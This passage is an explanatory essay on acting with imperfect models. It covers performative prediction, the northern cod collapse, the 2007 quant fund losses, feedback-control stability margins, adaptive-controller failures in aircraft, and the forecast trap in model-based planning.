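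A public forecast can be right even if it changes the outcome it predicts. Suppose a published poll affects how people vote. A candidate's actual vote share cannot be below a prediction of 0% or above a prediction of 100%. If her share changes continuously with the prediction, some prediction from 0% to 100% must come true, though a pollster who does not know how voters will react still has to find it.

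### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers now study this problem as performative prediction, a term introduced by Perdomo and colleagues in *Performative Prediction* (2020) for cases in which using a model changes the data it has to predict. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest average loss of all available models on the data that arise when it is in use, so refitting it to those data would leave it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss when each available model is scored on the data that its own use would produce.

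Suppose a bank forecasts what percentage of a group of borrowers will default, and charges them more interest when the forecast is higher. The extra payments cause more defaults, so the average default rate, in percent, is 10 + 0.5 × forecast. The bank first forecasts 0% and sees 10% default. It changes its forecast to 10% and sees 15%, then to 15% and sees 17.5%. Each new forecast halves the distance to 20%, which is the stable forecast because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

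At that point the bank's forecast of 20% is right on average, but half the defaults happen because of the interest the bank charges based on that forecast. The 20% default rate therefore depends on the bank's interest rate as well as on the borrowers.

If random variation in the default rate is the same whatever the forecast, a forecast of 20 is also optimal. Suppose instead that the variance equals the forecast. The average squared error is the variance plus the square of the average miss, so a forecast of 20 has an error of 20 + 0 = 20. With a forecast of 18, the average default rate is 19, so the error is 18 + 1 = 19. Announcing the lower forecast makes the outcome less variable, which is why 18 is optimal even though the forecaster knows it will be too low on average.

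A forecaster who is paid for accuracy would have a reason not to announce what she believes if her forecast could influence the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) finds that in a prediction market where each trader has little influence on the outcome, the market's forecasts end up close to ones that are accurate once announced.

### When refitting does not converge

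Refitting works in the bank example because the default rate moves by only half as much as the forecast. The table shows what happens when outcomes respond differently to the forecast, f. The outcomes are changes from some normal level, so they can be negative.

| Average outcome | Successive forecasts | Forecast that would come true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 0.5f | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 … | 20 |
| 10 − 0.5f | 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 … | 6.67 |
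| 10 − f | 0, 10, 0, 10, 0 … | 5 |
| 10 − 1.5f | 0, 10, −5, 17.5, −16.25 … | 4 |
| 10 + 1.5f | 0, 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 … | −20 |

Every row of the table has a correct forecast, but refitting reaches it only if the outcome moves by less than the forecast does. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the general condition, which Perdomo and colleagues proved. Refitting converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1, as in the table. If the condition fails, refitting may still converge, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

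Several forecasters can destabilise one another even if each would converge alone. Suppose two banks lend to the same people and the default rate is 10 + 0.6 × the first bank's forecast + 0.6 × the second's. If both start at 0 and refit together, their forecasts go to 10, then 22, then 36.4, and keep rising. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) derives a threshold for the combined strength of such effects, below which all the forecasters converge to a unique stable point from any starting point.

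Averaging over past rounds can also help. In the fourth row of the table, a forecaster who uses the average of all past outcomes forecasts 10, 2.5, 3.75 and 3.91, and soon settles near 4. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that refitting on data from a few past rounds can make the process converge on a wider range of problems. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), the learner retrains repeatedly and then uses one of the resulting models at random. For suitable loss functions, this approaches stability with limited data, no matter how the data respond. Limited data make each refit noisy, and *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) reduces the noise by discarding the early rounds and averaging the later ones.

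However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable point can be the worst choice available, even when refitting converges to it. Suppose a bus company pays n²/2 pounds a day to run n buses, and each bus earns z pounds a day. If the company treats z as fixed, its best choice is to run z buses. But more frequent service attracts more passengers, so z is actually 0.75n. With 40 buses, each earns £30, so the company cuts the fleet to 30. Each bus then earns £22.50, so the company cuts again. Every cut is the best response to the latest figures, but daily profit falls from £400 to £225 and eventually to nothing.

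Retraining can also degrade language models. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* cites several studies in which models repeatedly trained on generated text lost some of the variety in the original data.

### The northern cod

Cod supported a fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador for about five centuries. Foreign trawlers then helped raise the catch to 800,000 tons in 1968, and the stock collapsed. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters within 200 miles of its coast. It planned to rebuild the stock by limiting the annual catch to about a fifth of the exploitable fish, and for several years this seemed to work. In 1992 the government closed the fishery because the cod had almost disappeared.

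*Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990) reported the findings of a panel that the fisheries minister had asked to explain why scientists had suddenly lowered their estimates of the stock. By late 1988 it was apparent that the rate of fishing since 1977 had been at least double what was planned.

Scientists can't count the cod directly, so they infer their number partly from the catch. In Harris's example, a catch of 150,000 tons implies a stock of 600,000 tons if it was a quarter of the stock, but a million tons if it was only 15%. To estimate the fraction caught, the scientists used research surveys and the catch rate, which is how much the offshore trawlers caught for a given amount of fishing. They assumed that the catch rate was proportional to the number of fish.

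Canadian trawlers became much more efficient between 1980 and 1985 as their crews learned and their equipment improved. If boats become 50% better at catching fish while the stock falls by a fifth, the catch rate rises by 20%. Scientists interpreted the higher catch rates as a sign that the stock was growing. It did grow until about 1984, because there were many young fish, but less than the scientists believed.

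The panel could see the error by estimating the fishing mortality rate from different parts of the data. For older cod in 1988, the estimate was 0.34 from trawler catch rates from 1978 onwards, and 0.45 from only those from 1986 onwards. The second estimate was close to the government's revised figure. For a given catch, the lower rate implies a stock about a third larger. The scientists could not have made this comparison earlier, when they had only a few years of data.

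Policy therefore helped determine how catch rates related to the number of fish, as it did with the parameters that Lucas described. Because Canada claimed the fishing grounds, a Canadian fleet that was still learning replaced most of the foreign trawlers, and Harris suggests that later company quotas may have made that fleet less efficient. Catch rates also depended on how the fish behaved. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* (1996) proposes that the cod gathered in a small, constant number of dense groups, which drew in fish from the surrounding water. Trawlers that found these groups could keep catching plenty of fish as the total number fell.

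Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse*, concluded that using commercial catch rates creates a major risk of overestimating a stock. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, tried other relations between catch rate and stock size and also estimated the stock from research surveys alone. Shelton agreed that catch rates inflated the estimates in some years, but found no evidence that the assumed relation between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse.

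Harris identifies several other errors. An unusually high survey result in 1986 probably came from a change in the survey's timing. The scientists had poor figures for fish that crews threw back dead, and inshore fishermen's doubts about the official estimates got too little attention for years. *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* alleges that officials influenced how information about the cod reached the public, and that this harmed efforts to sustain the stock.

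Researchers still disagree about the natural causes. Harris reported a recent fall in the number of young fish. *Why do fish stocks collapse?* (1997) found no such fall among the generations that mattered most in six collapsed Canadian cod stocks, and its tests would almost certainly have detected an overall drop of 20%. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* names excessive fishing as the only significant cause. But offshore surveys kept finding fewer cod after commercial fishing stopped in 1992, which is hard to explain by fishing alone.

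The misspecified model best explains why Canada could fish at twice the planned rate for a decade without noticing. It explains the last two years before the closure much less well, because by then the panel had told the government to cut the fishing mortality rate from at least 0.45 to 0.30 immediately, and to 0.20 as soon as possible. Even so, the panel saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival.

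### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer suffered the worst losses in their history. Many were market-neutral, meaning they bought shares their models favoured and bet an equal amount against others, so that the effects of general market movements would cancel out. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

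Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2011) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* that if daily returns followed a normal distribution, a 25-sigma loss would occur about once in 10¹³⁵ years. Several such losses in a row are overwhelming evidence against the model that produced the 25-sigma figure, and we can learn almost nothing from them about how unlucky Goldman was.

Khandani and Lo (2007) had no access to the funds' records, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy that each day buys the previous day's worst-performing US shares and bets against the best. The strategy lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% on 7, 8 and 9 August. Its daily returns in 2006 had a standard deviation of 0.52%, so under a normal distribution a loss as large as that of 9 August would occur about once in 200,000 years. On 10 August the strategy gained 5.92%, which left it down 0.43%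 for the week. The main stock market indexes did not move unusually on 7 and 8 August.

Khandani and Lo inferred that a large fund had sold its holdings quickly, perhaps because it needed cash to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. Selling the shares it owned pushed their prices down, and buying back those it had bet against pushed their prices up. Other funds with similar holdings lost money and reduced their own positions, which moved prices further in the same directions. To show that the merits of the strategy hardly matter, Khandani and Lo imagine several large funds that buy every share with an odd identification number and bet against every share with an even one. If one fund closes its positions quickly, the others will lose money.

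The risk to each fund depended on how many other funds held the same shares and how much they had borrowed, but the funds' models treated price movements as independent of the funds' own trading. While the strategy was profitable, past data showed low volatility. Funds used this to justify borrowing more, which made a forced sale more damaging. Cutting positions after a large loss looked prudent under each fund's own model, but it deepened the losses and caused many funds to miss part of the rebound.

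Goldman similarly blamed its losses on forced selling and limited liquidity rather than news about the companies whose shares it held, in a report quoted in The New York Times' *The Quants Explain Disaster* (2007). This explanation was convenient for a bank whose clients had lost money, but the rapid rebound supports it. In a follow-up study using transaction records, Khandani and Lo (2011) found signs that funds had been reducing their positions throughout July. Their simulations pointed to a brief bout of selling on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August, and suggested that traders who normally absorb such sales had temporarily withdrawn from 8 August.

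Misspecification explains the figure of 25 standard deviations and some of the excessive borrowing, but it did not start the selling. A fund with a correct risk model would still have lost money if it held the same shares as other funds, although it would have had reason to borrow less. Competition discouraged this, because a manager who borrowed less than others would have reported lower returns until August 2007. The average daily return of Khandani and Lo's test strategy, before trading costs, had fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, so funds needed to borrow more to earn what investors expected.

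## Feedback control with an imperfect model

Reacting to errors usually helps, as it did when the person who had missed the moving cart let go of the table-tennis ball earlier on the second try. But the hedge funds that cut their positions in August 2007 made their losses worse by reacting to them. Control engineers use the term feedback for measuring the result, comparing it with the goal and adjusting the action. In open-loop control, someone uses a model to choose an action and does not adjust it afterwards.

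Suppose an operator wants 10 litres of water a minute from a pipe. In her model, each turn of the valve adds 1 litre a minute, but in reality it adds 1.5. In open loop, she opens the valve 10 turns and gets 15 litres a minute.

With feedback, she reads the flow meter every minute and turns the valve by k turns for each litre of error. If each turn changes the flow by g litres, every correction multiplies the error by 1 − kg. The predictions in the table are what she would expect if she blamed the extra 5 litres on a constant outside cause and still believed that g = 1.

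| Minute | Predicted flow, k = 0.5 | Actual flow, k = 0.5 | Predicted flow, k = 1.4 | Actual flow, k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 11.25 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 11.25 | 10.31 | 10.8 | 16.05 |
| 3 | 10.63 | 10.08 | 9.68 | 3.35 |
| 4 | 10.31 | 10.02 | 10.13 | 17.32 |

With k = 0.5, the error shrinks to a quarter of its size every minute. The valve settles at 6.67 turns, although the operator never finds out that g is 1.5. *The Feedback Amplifier*, by the control engineer Karl Johan Åström, lists making "good systems from bad components" among the things feedback can do. With k = 1.4, the model predicts that each error will be 0.4 times the size of the last, with the opposite sign, but each is actually 1.1 times the size of the last. The error therefore grows, and the operator would do better to leave the valve alone.

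The error shrinks whenever kg is between 0 and 2, so k = 0.5 works for any positive g below 4. The operator therefore doesn't need to know the exact value of g, only an upper limit on it and which way to turn the valve. If g is negative, every positive k drives the flow further from the target. The funds of August 2007 in effect made this mistake, and their corrections increased the error.

### Stability margins

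The operator's equation had a wrong parameter but the right form. Suppose the meter also shows the flow one minute late, a delay her model leaves out. With k = 0.7 and an up-to-date meter, the error would fall to a twentieth of its size every minute. With the late meter, the flow swings up and down about every six minutes, and the swings grow by about 2.5% a minute, because she keeps correcting errors she has already corrected. The delay lowers the limit on kg from 2 to 1.

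Stability margins measure how much error a feedback loop can tolerate. A correction that arrives half a cycle late adds to a swing instead of opposing it, and if the correction is also at least as large as the swing that prompted it, the swing never dies out. The gain margin is the factor by which the system's response could increase before this happens. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop could tolerate, in degrees, where 360 degrees is a full cycle. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture, gives the standard US military requirements for flight control as a gain margin of 6 decibels (a factor of 2) and a phase margin of 45 degrees.

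If g were 1, the loop with the late meter and k = 0.5 would just meet both requirements, with a gain margin of 2 and a phase margin of about 47 degrees. The loop is stable at the true g of 1.5, and it would also be stable if g were 1 and the meter were two minutes late. But if g is 1.5 and the meter is two minutes late, the loop is unstable. Each margin measures the tolerance for one error when the rest of the model is right.

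### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margin

By the 1970s, engineers could calculate the best controller for a given model. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, the model is linear, the noise is normally distributed, and the designer minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. A Kalman filter estimates the system's state by combining the model with noisy measurements. A controller that can measure the whole state directly needs no filter, and the optimal design then tolerates large errors in gain and phase. It stays stable if the true gain is more than half the model's value, and its phase margin is at least 60 degrees.

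*Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that controllers with the filter have no such guarantee. Its counterexample is an unstable system with two state variables. The designer chooses a weight q on errors relative to control effort, and the filter assumes random disturbances of intensity σ. The optimal controller fails if the true gain is 6% above the model's when q and σ are both 1, or 0.1% above when both are 1,000. The filter uses the model's gain to work out how the system has responded to past control actions, so an error in the gain also distorts the state estimate.

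In Doyle's example, raising the assumed disturbance or lowering the weight on control effort reduces the margins, although engineers often made these changes to make a design less sensitive to errors. The example shows that optimality for the model is no evidence that a controller will work on a slightly different system, though it does not show that every LQG controller is fragile. Doyle concluded that designers must test the margins of each design. He also suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter, which gives up some optimality for robustness.

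### Certifying a whole set of systems

George Zames's small-gain theorem of 1966 lets designers allow for many kinds of model error at once. A system's gain is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. If two stable systems feed into each other and the product of their gains is below 1, the loop is stable, because a disturbance shrinks each time it goes round.

To apply the theorem, an engineer writes the true system as the model plus an unknown error. The error is one of the two systems in the loop, and the model and controller together are the other. For the valve with an up-to-date meter, this second system has a gain of 1 when k = 0.5 and about 2.33 when k = 1.4. The theorem certifies k = 0.5 for any model error with a gain below 1, but k = 1.4 only for errors with a gain below about 0.43. The actual error has a gain of 0.5, so the theorem certifies k = 0.5 but not k = 1.4.

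The certificate for k = 0.5 covers every g between 0 and 2, even if g drifts within that range. It is stricter than necessary, since a constant g of 3 would do no harm but falls outside it. Engineers can make it less strict by setting a separate limit on the error at each frequency. For example, the one-minute delay barely changes slow swings but reverses the fastest ones, to which a controller with k = 0.5 responds weakly. Separate limits certify the loop with the late meter, while a single limit for all frequencies would not.

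The guarantee depends on the assumed limit on the model's error being correct. An engineer who believes that the error is at most 0.4 can prove that k = 1.4 is safe, but the proof does not cover the real system. The same applies to similar robust decision rules developed by economists and machine-learning researchers.

### Adaptive controllers and unmodelled dynamics

Another approach is to use an adaptive controller, which keeps adjusting its own parameters to reduce the difference between the system's output and that of a reference model representing the desired behaviour. By about 1980, researchers had proved that several such controllers were stable even if the system's parameters were not known in advance. But the proofs assumed a known relative degree, roughly the number of stages of lag between input and output.

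Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated what happens when this assumption is false. Their controller was suited to a system with a single lag of one second, but they gave the system two further lags of about a fifteenth of a second each. They then made the target oscillate at 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second), the frequency at which the total lag reaches half a cycle. The system became unstable within 20 seconds. It did not become unstable when the target's oscillation was slightly larger but at half that frequency.

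Disturbances caused a slower failure. When Rohrs and colleagues kept the target constant and added a sinusoidal disturbance at 8 radians per second, the output seemed to settle and gave little warning of trouble. But one of the controller's parameters kept drifting, and after several minutes the loop became unstable. The adjustment rule multiplies the output error by a measured signal and adds up the results. If both contain the same sine wave, their product includes its square, which has a positive average, so the total keeps growing. Halving the disturbance only delays the failure, making it take about four times as long.

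In a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Åström explained that a constant target gives the controller too little information to set its two parameters. Many combinations produce the same output, so a disturbance can push the parameters from one combination to another. The overconfident artist had the same difficulty telling talent from demand while he kept his effort constant. Åström noted that several practical systems check whether the signals are informative enough and, if not, add small test signals or switch the adaptation off. Rohrs and colleagues did not think test signals were a complete cure, because the signals have to be strong at low frequencies to outweigh the destabilising effects.

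Later researchers changed the algorithms. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved a robustness result for linear systems whose states can all be measured, using a method that keeps the adjustable parameters within set bounds. A 2021 IEEE Control Systems Society timeline describes adaptive control as widely used in industry.

### The loss of an X-15 in 1967

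An adaptive controller had contributed to a fatal accident long before Rohrs ran his simulations. One of the three X-15s, American rocket-powered research aircraft, had an adaptive flight control system, the Honeywell MH-96. That aircraft broke up on 15 November 1967, killing the pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, a later NASA review, calls this the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive control system.

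According to NASA, an electrical disturbance during the climb made the aircraft harder to control. It reached 266,000 feet (81 kilometres), its heading drifted, and it began to spin while flying at about five times the speed of sound. *The Loss of Maj. Michael Adams in X-15A-3* recounts that engineers knew nothing about how an X-15 would behave in a supersonic spin and had no recommended way to recover from one. Adams came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down and diving, but high enough to have a good chance of landing. The MH-96 then began to oscillate, and the aircraft pitched up and down more and more violently until it broke apart.

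Control surfaces exert more force in thicker air, so a descending aircraft responds more strongly to the same movement of its controls. This corresponds to a rise in g in the valve example, so k has to fall to keep the loop stable. The MH-96 was supposed to lower its own gain for this reason, but the oscillation prevented it.

According to NASA, the cockpit instruments were accurate, and the accident board concluded that Adams had let the heading drift because of distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo. The electrical disturbance had degraded the control system and added to his workload. The board attributed the break-up during re-entry to the MH-96.

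Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that attributes the crash to "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". This describes the last stage of the accident well but does not explain the aircraft's spin, for which the pilot's errors and the electrical fault matter more. A more robust controller might have given the pilot, Adams, time to pull out of the dive, but it would not have corrected his misreading of the display.

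### Bode's integral

Even a perfect model would not remove every limit on feedback. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, found a limit that applies to any linear controller. Let S be the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at a given frequency. If S is 0.1, the controller removes nine-tenths of the disturbance, and if S is 2, the controller doubles it. Provided that the system and the controller both stop responding at high enough frequencies,

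∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × (sum of the growth rates of the unstable modes)

where the integral runs over all frequencies ω from zero upwards. An unstable mode is a deviation that grows by itself, like the lean of a stick balanced on a fingertip. A stable system has none, so its integral is zero, and any reduction in disturbances at some frequencies requires an equal increase at others, measured on the logarithmic scale. For an unstable system the increase has to be larger than the reduction. Stein calls the quantity "dirt" and compares a control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never gets rid of any.

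Some theorists argued that the integral hardly matters, because a designer can spread the increase thinly over an unlimited range of high frequencies. Stein replied that this would require precise control of the system's response at frequencies where no model is accurate. The range in which engineers can rely on the response, which he calls the available bandwidth, is always finite. Unmodelled dynamics, slow actuators and slow computers all limit it. A better model can widen the range over which a designer spreads the increase, but it cannot reduce the total.

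Stein uses the integral to explain why short sticks are hard to balance. If an upright stick of length L metres has its weight at the top, its tilt grows at a rate of p = √(9.81/L) per second. People can respond to movements of up to about 2 cycles (12.6 radians) per second. If they spread the increase in S evenly over that range, S is at least e^(πp/12.6). This is about 2.2 for a one-metre stick but about 12 for a 10-centimetre stick, so small mistakes immediately become large ones.

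The X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, was unstable, with a growth rate of up to 6 per second, about the same as that of a one-foot stick balanced upright. Its available bandwidth was only about 40 radians per second, because its body flexed at higher frequencies and its computers updated their commands 80 times a second. With the performance the designers wanted at low frequencies, S had to reach at least 1.75 at some frequency, which is too high for the required phase margin of 45 degrees. Several teams used advanced design software without noticing this, and agreed only late in the project that no controller could meet the requirement. The X-29 flew under an exemption and completed 374 test flights without an accident, so a margin below the standard is a risk but does not make failure certain.

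### The Gripen crashes

The Saab JAS 39 Gripen is also unstable without its control system, though according to Stein its instability grows about half as fast as the X-29's. A prototype crashed while landing on 2 February 1989, during one of the first test flights, and another Gripen crashed in August 1993. Stein attributes both accidents to unstable oscillations in which the actuators that move the control surfaces reached their limits.

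A real control surface has a maximum speed, which a linear model leaves out. When a command is large and quick, the surface falls behind, which has much the same effect as the operator's late meter. Stein simulated the X-29's controller with this speed limit included. Small commands produced a normal response, but once the surfaces reached their maximum speed, a slightly larger command sent the aircraft out of control.

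When the controls have limited force, any unstable system can deviate too far to be recovered. Suppose an aircraft's nose swings away from its intended angle at 3 degrees per second for every degree of deviation, and the controls can push it back at no more than 6 degrees per second. Once the deviation exceeds 2 degrees, no control law can bring it back. Stein describes the Chernobyl reactor in 1986 as an example. All the available control rods went in at full speed, but too slowly to stop the rise in power.

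Press reports after the first Gripen crash suggested that the control hardware had worked properly. The pilots were part of the control loop, because large stick movements help drive the actuators to their limits, but Stein does not divide the blame between the pilots and the control laws. Engineers already knew that actuators have a maximum speed, but the error was still structural, because the control laws worked only in conditions where a model without that limit was adequate.

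Backup systems did not protect the Gripen from this error. Its three digital control channels and three analogue spares guarded against the failure of individual parts, but not against a design fault that every channel shared. Saab redesigned the control laws after the first crash, but this did not prevent the second. A further redesign worked, and Saab had delivered 30 aircraft by 1996. Stein had warned in 1989 that such repairs had limits. Feedback that reduces sensitivity to disturbances at some frequencies increases it at others, and designing for a lower bandwidth leaves a narrower range of frequencies over which to spread that increase.

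### Does every good controller contain a model?

The operator at the valve reached her target with a wrong model, and she could have reached it knowing only a direction and an upper limit. Yet many people believe a 1970 theorem proves that every good controller must contain a model of the system it controls.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, consider a system whose possible states have known probabilities and a regulator whose response, together with the state, determines the outcome. They call a regulator optimal if its outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, meaning they vary as little as possible. If a regulator gives different responses to the same state and the outcomes differ, using the response with the more common outcome more often would make the outcomes less varied, so the regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator's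 responses to a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it would remain optimal if it used only one of them. The simplest optimal regulator thus always gives the same response to the same state. Conant and Ashby call it a model of the system because its responses are a function of the system's states.

This is a very weak sense of "model". Someone who wants constant light in a room can close the shutters and leave a lamp on. The response to all weather is then "shutters closed". A constant response is still a function of the weather, so by this definition the closed shutters are a model of the weather. The entropy criterion also doesn't measure whether the outcome is the desired one, so a heating system that always keeps a house at 40°C scores as well as one that always keeps it at 20°C. The theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby acknowledge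 that others can do equally well without being models, but call them unnecessarily complex.

Conant and Ashby also considered feedback from errors primitive, because the regulator responds only after an error has occurred. A cow in icy air does better, since its skin senses the cold and its body produces more heat before its blood cools. But responding to the cause before an error occurs requires knowing how large the response should be, and the operator who relied on such knowledge in open loop ended up 5 litres a minute off target.

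The strong reading of the theorem is still in use. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) assumes that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) doubts that the theorem is relevant to neural networks, partly because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a more informative result in the 1970s, the internal model principle. Suppose the operator instead keeps the valve open 9 turns for each litre of current shortfall. The flow settles at 9.3 litres, short of 10, because with no shortfall the valve would be shut. Her original rule does reach 10 because it moves the valve only when there is an error. The valve's position acts as a memory that holds a constant value, matching the constant target.

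If the target rises by 1 litre a minute every minute, a controller that stores only a constant lags behind it. With k = 0.5, the flow stays 1.33 litres a minute below the target indefinitely. A controller that also stores the rate of increase can remove the lag.

*The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) states the general result. A controller that uses feedback from the error and keeps the error at exactly zero must contain a copy of the process that generates the signals it has to follow. When the error is zero, feedback supplies no information, so the controller has to produce the necessary changes itself. If the error must also stay at zero when the system's parameters vary, feedback is necessary too. The result requires further technical conditions, and it applies to perfect regulation, whereas many useful controllers only keep errors small. The required model represents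 the outside signals, not the system under control. The operator's rule, for example, contains a model of a constant target but does not include g.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) try to defend the intuition behind Conant and Ashby's title, even though artificial-life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. The paper proves that whenever an agent can keep itself and its environment within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment, and these beliefs change consistently as new inputs arrive. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to interpret the agent.

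None of these theorems shows that a good controller must contain a model that can predict how the system will respond to a new action. Some later theorems about AI agents reach stronger conclusions, but they rely on stronger assumptions. The operator could manage without such predictions because her early mistakes did little harm and she could correct them within minutes.

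## Choosing actions by searching a model

Trial and error was enough for the operator at the valve, but it does not work when a bad action is expensive or its effects take years to appear. People and computer programs often plan with a model instead. They predict the result of each possible course of action and choose the one with the best predicted result.

A planner needs the model to rank the options correctly. If every prediction is too high by 10, the ranking is still right, but an error of 0.1 in one prediction can reverse the ranking of two close options. The more accurate of two models may therefore lead to the worse decision.

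### The forecast trap

Suppose a lake can hold 100 tons of fish, and a stock of x tons grows by 0.4x(1 − x/100) tons a year. Growth peaks at 10 tons a year, when the stock is 50 tons, so the best long-run policy is to keep 50 tons in the lake and catch the 10 tons that grow back each year. The table compares managers who use two wrong models. The half-rate model assumes half the true growth rate, and the small-lake model assumes the lake can hold only 40 tons.

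| | Truth | Half-rate model | Small-lake model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth equation | 0.4x(1 − x/100) | 0.2x(1 − x/100) | 0.64x(1 − x/40) |
| Stock that seems best | 50 tons | 50 tons | 20 tons |
| Predicted yearly growth there | 10 tons | 5 tons | 6.4 tons |
| Actual yearly growth there | 10 tons | 10 tons | 6.4 tons |

The manager with the half-rate model catches as much as anyone could, even though she underestimates growth by half every year, while the manager with the small-lake model makes perfect forecasts and catches 36% less. The second manager would discover her mistake if she let the stock recover to 50 tons, where it would gain 10 tons a year instead of losing the 8 her model predicts. But because she expects that loss, she has no reason to try, and like the overconfident artist, she sees only data that confirm her model.

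Boettiger (2022), in *The Forecast Trap*, named this problem and demonstrated it in simulated fisheries. In one simulation, a manager set the yearly catch of a single species using one of two wrong models. One model forecast the stock much more accurately, both with and without fishing, but led to overfishing. The other forecast badly, but its growth curve peaked at almost the right stock size, so the policy derived from it was indistinguishable from the best one.

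Learning from the data produced worse results than ignoring it. Boettiger gave a manager a 99% initial belief in the model with the better policy and let her update it by comparing forecasts with observations. After one round, she switched almost entirely to the model that forecast better. Boettiger puts the loss at 58% of the value of using the other model throughout, or 32% when the manager could choose among 42 models. Correctly used information is guaranteed not to harm a decision-maker on average only if the true model is among her candidates and her initial probabilities are right.

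This comparison favours the manager who doesn't learn, because she starts out nearly certain of the model with the better policy. If she had started out nearly certain of the model that forecasts better, ignoring the data would have kept her in the trap. The experiment shows that learning can do harm, but it is not a reason to stop learning.

Boettiger's other example is closer to real fishery management. In the simulated ecosystem, striped bass and cormorants eat three species of herring. The manager can count only the bass and the cormorants, and must choose fixed levels of fishing for bass and herring at the start. Her objective gives half the weight to conserving cormorants and the rest to the two harvests. One model accurately predicted a steady decline in both bass and cormorants, but the policy based on it achieved only 38% of the best attainable result. The policy based on another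 model, which overestimated bass and underestimated cormorants, came close to the best result.

The accurate model in this example correctly predicted the decline that its policy caused. A manager using it would have seen the ecosystem deteriorate as predicted and concluded that nothing better was possible.

Boettiger does not claim to know how common the trap is, and accepts that better forecasts often lead to better decisions. He expects the trap to be more common when managers can observe only part of a complex system and have few actions to choose from. In the single-species simulation, including the true model among the candidates would have avoided the trap, because that model would have given both the best forecasts and the best policy.

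### Which errors reach the decision

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, September 2026) reports a controlled experiment that measured how far a model's accuracy can diverge from the quality of the plans made with it. The experiment used a simple game on an eight-by-eight grid, in which a simulated agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 moves. Twelve numbers describe the state of the game. Six of them matter for the task: the coordinates of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe distractions, such as an object that moves at random.

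Wang and colleagues built 48 models by adding different amounts of noise to the true rules, some of it on the numbers that matter and some on the distractions. They also trained seven neural networks to predict the game. They paired each model with the same kind of planner, which compares all sequences of moves up to a fixed length, makes the first move of the best one, and plans again from the new position. With the 48 noisy models, the planner looked four moves ahead and so compared 256 sequences.

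Across all 55 models, the rank correlation between total prediction error and success was only −0.25. (A correlation of −1 would mean that the more accurate of any two models always did better.) The correlation between decision-relevant error, which counts only the six numbers that matter to the decision, and success was −0.84. Two models had total errors of 0.151 and 0.152, but the planner reached the goal 97% of the time with one and 37% with the other. Noise on the distractions alone could raise the total error from 0.02 to 1.86 without reducing the success rate.

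Which model errors matter depends on the task. In a second version of the game, a colour that had previously been a distraction determined which of two exits was the goal and which was a deadly hazard. Wang and colleagues compared a model that was often wrong about the colour with one that was often wrong about a different distraction. Both had achieved 97% in the original game. In the new version, the model with the colour errors fell to 82%, even though its total error was slightly lower, while the other stayed at 97%.

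The study is strong evidence that total error can be a poor guide to planning, but part of the result follows from the study's design. The planner uses only the six relevant numbers and evaluates positions with an exact table of their value, which no real planner would have. Wang and colleagues also knew which numbers mattered because they had designed the game. When they tried to estimate relevance from data, they assigned about 40% of the weight to distractions, and their measure was no better than total error.

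The correlations also mostly reflect the 48 artificial models. Among the seven neural networks, neither measure ranked the models reliably, and both correlations had the wrong sign. The network with the lowest decision-relevant error succeeded only 4% of the time. Its training had left out the distractions, and over several steps its predictions drifted into states unlike any in its training data. Another network, trained separately on random moves, had so few key pickups in its training data that it never learned that the agent carries the key afterwards. Its average errors were small, but the planner never reached the goal with it, because every route through the door looked impossible. Decision-relevant error is still an average, so it can be low even when a model mispredicts a rare event on which the whole plan depends.

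### Value equivalence

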